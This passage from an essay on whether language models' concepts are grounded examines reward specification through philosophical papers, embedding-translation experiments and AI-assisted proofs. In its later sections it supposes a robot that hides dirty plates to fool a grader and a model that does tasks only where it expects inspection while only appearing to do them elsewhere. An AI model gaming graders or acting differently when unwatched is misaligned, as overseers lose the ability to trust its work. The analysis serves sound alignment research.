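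The arrangement of the vectors often resembles the arrangement of the things the words describe. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, GPT-3 was given the numerical codes for a few colours and then produced good codes for other colour words. They don't think this resemblance is enough, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets of things. They add two conditions, which the February 2026 version of their paper takes from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and it must have survived a selection process because it carried that information.

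On their view, language models can meet both conditions. The information can come through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned the word through a chain of people that leads back to the uranium itself. The selection can come from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If developers reward true answers, the states that help produce them persist because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction may be enough in narrow domains. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces.

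Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models work around the grounding problem without solving it. In their diagram of how people and models reach claims about the world, people have an arrow directly to the world, representing experience, and models don't. Models learn patterns in text whose words people have already connected to things. For example, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France. Floridi and colleagues argue that adding pictures doesn't change this, because a picture file is another representation that people have made.

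This is a very demanding standard. Floridi and colleagues apply the same objection to a robot with cameras and touch sensors, so they need to explain why signals from a retina count as contact with the world and signals from a camera don't. They point out that human perception combines with bodily action and that speakers have to justify their claims to one another. Those differences are real, but it isn't obvious that an internal state needs either of them in order to be about Paris.

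The sharper objection, from Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026), is that theories of this type became credible by explaining animals, whose ancestors survived by finding food and avoiding danger. Developers select language models for producing adequate language, so the models' connection to the world comes secondhand, from human raters. Cojocariu concludes that no verbal test can distinguish a grounded model from one that is merely very good with words.

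In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) takes a middle position and questions whether a word refers by hooking onto an object. "Paris" may bring to mind a capital city, a museum, a terrorist attack or a childhood holiday. These are all thoughts about Paris because of a *referential profile*, an organised set of ways to recognise the city, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, draw conclusions about it and accept corrections. Writing preserves traces of such profiles, and training turns the traces into patterns of numbers that the context can activate. Rhee thinks any reference a language model has is derived from human reference but lacks the basis in perception and memory that human reference has.

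Much of this dispute is about whether to credit the model or the people who wrote the text, which matters little to designers. They could use a borrowed concept of happiness, provided that it kept tracking happiness when the usual signs no longer agreed. Cojocariu's point about raters does matter to them. Suppose one internal state carries information about whether people are happy, and another about whether a rater would think so. As long as the raters are right, both states help to produce answers that the raters approve, and training preserves both for the same reason. The history of selection, like the labels, therefore doesn't distinguish happiness from what a rater would take for happiness.

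### Translation without a bilingual text

Armstrong's encyclopaedia in Linear A was useless without a short bilingual text. Recent experiments show that a computer can sometimes do a comparable translation without one. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. A passage's vector in one model cannot be compared directly with its vector in another.

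The vec2vec method learns from a million passages in one model's vectors and a million in the other's, with no passage in both sets. It trains a translator to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original, and passages that were close together must stay close together. In tests with 8,192 passages at a time, the nearest match to a translated vector was the right passage in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models.

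This works because meanings form an irregular shape. If every concept had the same pattern of neighbours, a translator could rotate or reflect the whole arrangement and it would still match. Real collections of text have dense regions and gaps that line up in only one way. Jha and colleagues had to assume that both models share such a shape, and they knew that both sets contained English text. When they moved from general questions and answers to medical records, the share of correct matches fell to 1 per cent for one pair of models but stayed at 100 per cent for another.

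Matching pictures to words is harder. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to connect seven image models to three text models using images and captions that didn't belong together. Matching each pair of models separately failed in 68 of 105 attempts, but every attempt succeeded by the same standard when they first pooled all the image models and all the text models. The pooled version correctly named what was in a picture 19.6 per cent of the time on average across ten collections, up from 10.9 per cent. That accuracy is impressive for a system that never saw a picture with its caption, but it is far too low to support a reward.

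Yin and colleagues also found that a translation can score well on the measure it was trained to maximise even when its matches are wrong. A designer who looked only at that score could attach a reward to the wrong concept. To catch such errors, Yin and colleagues check whether translations fitted to other pairs of models support the same matches. This check detected failures on their main set of images.

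Researchers disagree about how far such agreement between models will go. The *Platonic representation hypothesis* holds that models converge on a shared picture of reality as they improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the match between language and vision models levels off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it keeps improving when the captions are clean and informative. Both report that models of pictures and models of text remain less alike than two models of the same kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. If they are converging on a picture of human text and photographs, two AIs could have exactly the same concept, yet it could differ from ours in a world full of fabricated videos.

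### Armstrong's prediction about ungrounded models

In 2020 Armstrong thought that the GPT models' symbols were almost certainly ungrounded. A text predictor might contain a full physical model of the world, including people, or a simpler model of how people produce text. The simpler model is enough to predict text well, so training doesn't push the system to develop the full one. Armstrong therefore expected the GPT series to level off at or near the best human ability. As a test, he suggested giving GPT-3 or a successor all the physics papers up to 1904 and seeing whether it could come up with relativity.

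As a forecast about AI in mathematics, this has failed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a generations-old question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, 2026). Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

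The argument behind the prediction has held up better than the prediction. Armstrong said that a model would keep its simpler account of people unless something pushed it to change, such as reinforcement learning. Developers have since trained models with reinforcement learning, and rewarding a system for correct proofs favors outputs that go beyond what people have written.

Mathematics also requires less grounding than any other subject. A computer can check a proof from its form alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the meaning of words like "and" and "or" may consist entirely in how they relate to other symbols, and much of mathematics could be similar. Relativity would have been a better test, because its claims about light and clocks had to be true of the world. These proofs show that AI can go beyond what the people it learned from had proved, but they reveal little about whether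 its concept of a happy person would stay intact if it saw many fabricated videos.

### Can designers just say what they want?

Designers could write "Make people happy. Videos of happy people don't count." There is a good argument that this would work. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified nearly all the possible meanings before hearing the word. A listener with a million concepts needs only about 20 bits to pick one out, which a sentence can easily supply. Modern language models can explain the difference between a happy person and a video of one, and list cases the designers forgot.

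But the sentence is an input to the model, and training determines what the model does with it. Let $I$ be the rule by which the model turns an instruction $g$ into a reward. Under $I_1$, the reward depends on whether what the instruction describes has happened. Under $I_2$, it depends on whether a grader would think it has. If the graders judge correctly throughout training, the two rules give the same rewards, as happy people and honest videos of them did, so the ambiguity is now in the rule of interpretation instead of the reward.

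More careful wording can't remove the ambiguity between $I_1$ and $I_2$. Suppose the designers add "I mean real happiness, and not what a grader would believe." The extra sentence is unnecessary for a model that follows $I_1$, and a model that follows $I_2$ will try to make graders believe it is pursuing real happiness. Gopher, the language model that output "What's 6?", showed on a small scale that a model's habits can differ from its instructions, since its training examples had made asking a question part of the task.

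Stating goals in words still has a large advantage, because one rule of interpretation applies to every instruction. Designers can't easily mislead a grader about whether a nation is happy, but they can mislead one about whether a kitchen is clean. They could ask a robot to clean a kitchen, show the grader only the worktops, and later open the cupboards. A robot that had pushed the dirty plates out of sight would lose reward. If the same rule governs its other tasks, this is evidence against $I_2$ for all of them, including those nobody can check. If each task had a separate reward function, it would be evidence only about the kitchen task.

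The new evidence is still consistent with other rules. Under one of them, the model does the task wherever somebody might check later and only appears to do it everywhere else. To rule this out, designers would need cases in which the model expects no inspection but is inspected anyway, and a capable model may learn to recognise those cases too.

Some instructions would be ambiguous even to a perfectly faithful reader. Floridi and colleagues give a strict standard for answering an unclear prompt. The answer should contain only what would be right in every situation that could have led someone to write the prompt. The standard can also apply to goals. "Make my mother happy" might come from someone whose mother is lonely, someone whose mother is in pain, or someone who has forgotten her birthday. Very few actions suit all three, so an AI that met the standard would usually have to ask. It might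 also find that its designers had never decided what happiness means for people who can't form new memories.

The model's concept may also differ from ours while looking the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that what a language model represents is partly or fully "alien", because its training had little in common with a human life. The model's concept of happiness could agree with ours in every conversation so far, and the model could pursue it faithfully. The designers would discover the difference only when the model acted in a situation those conversations hadn't covered.
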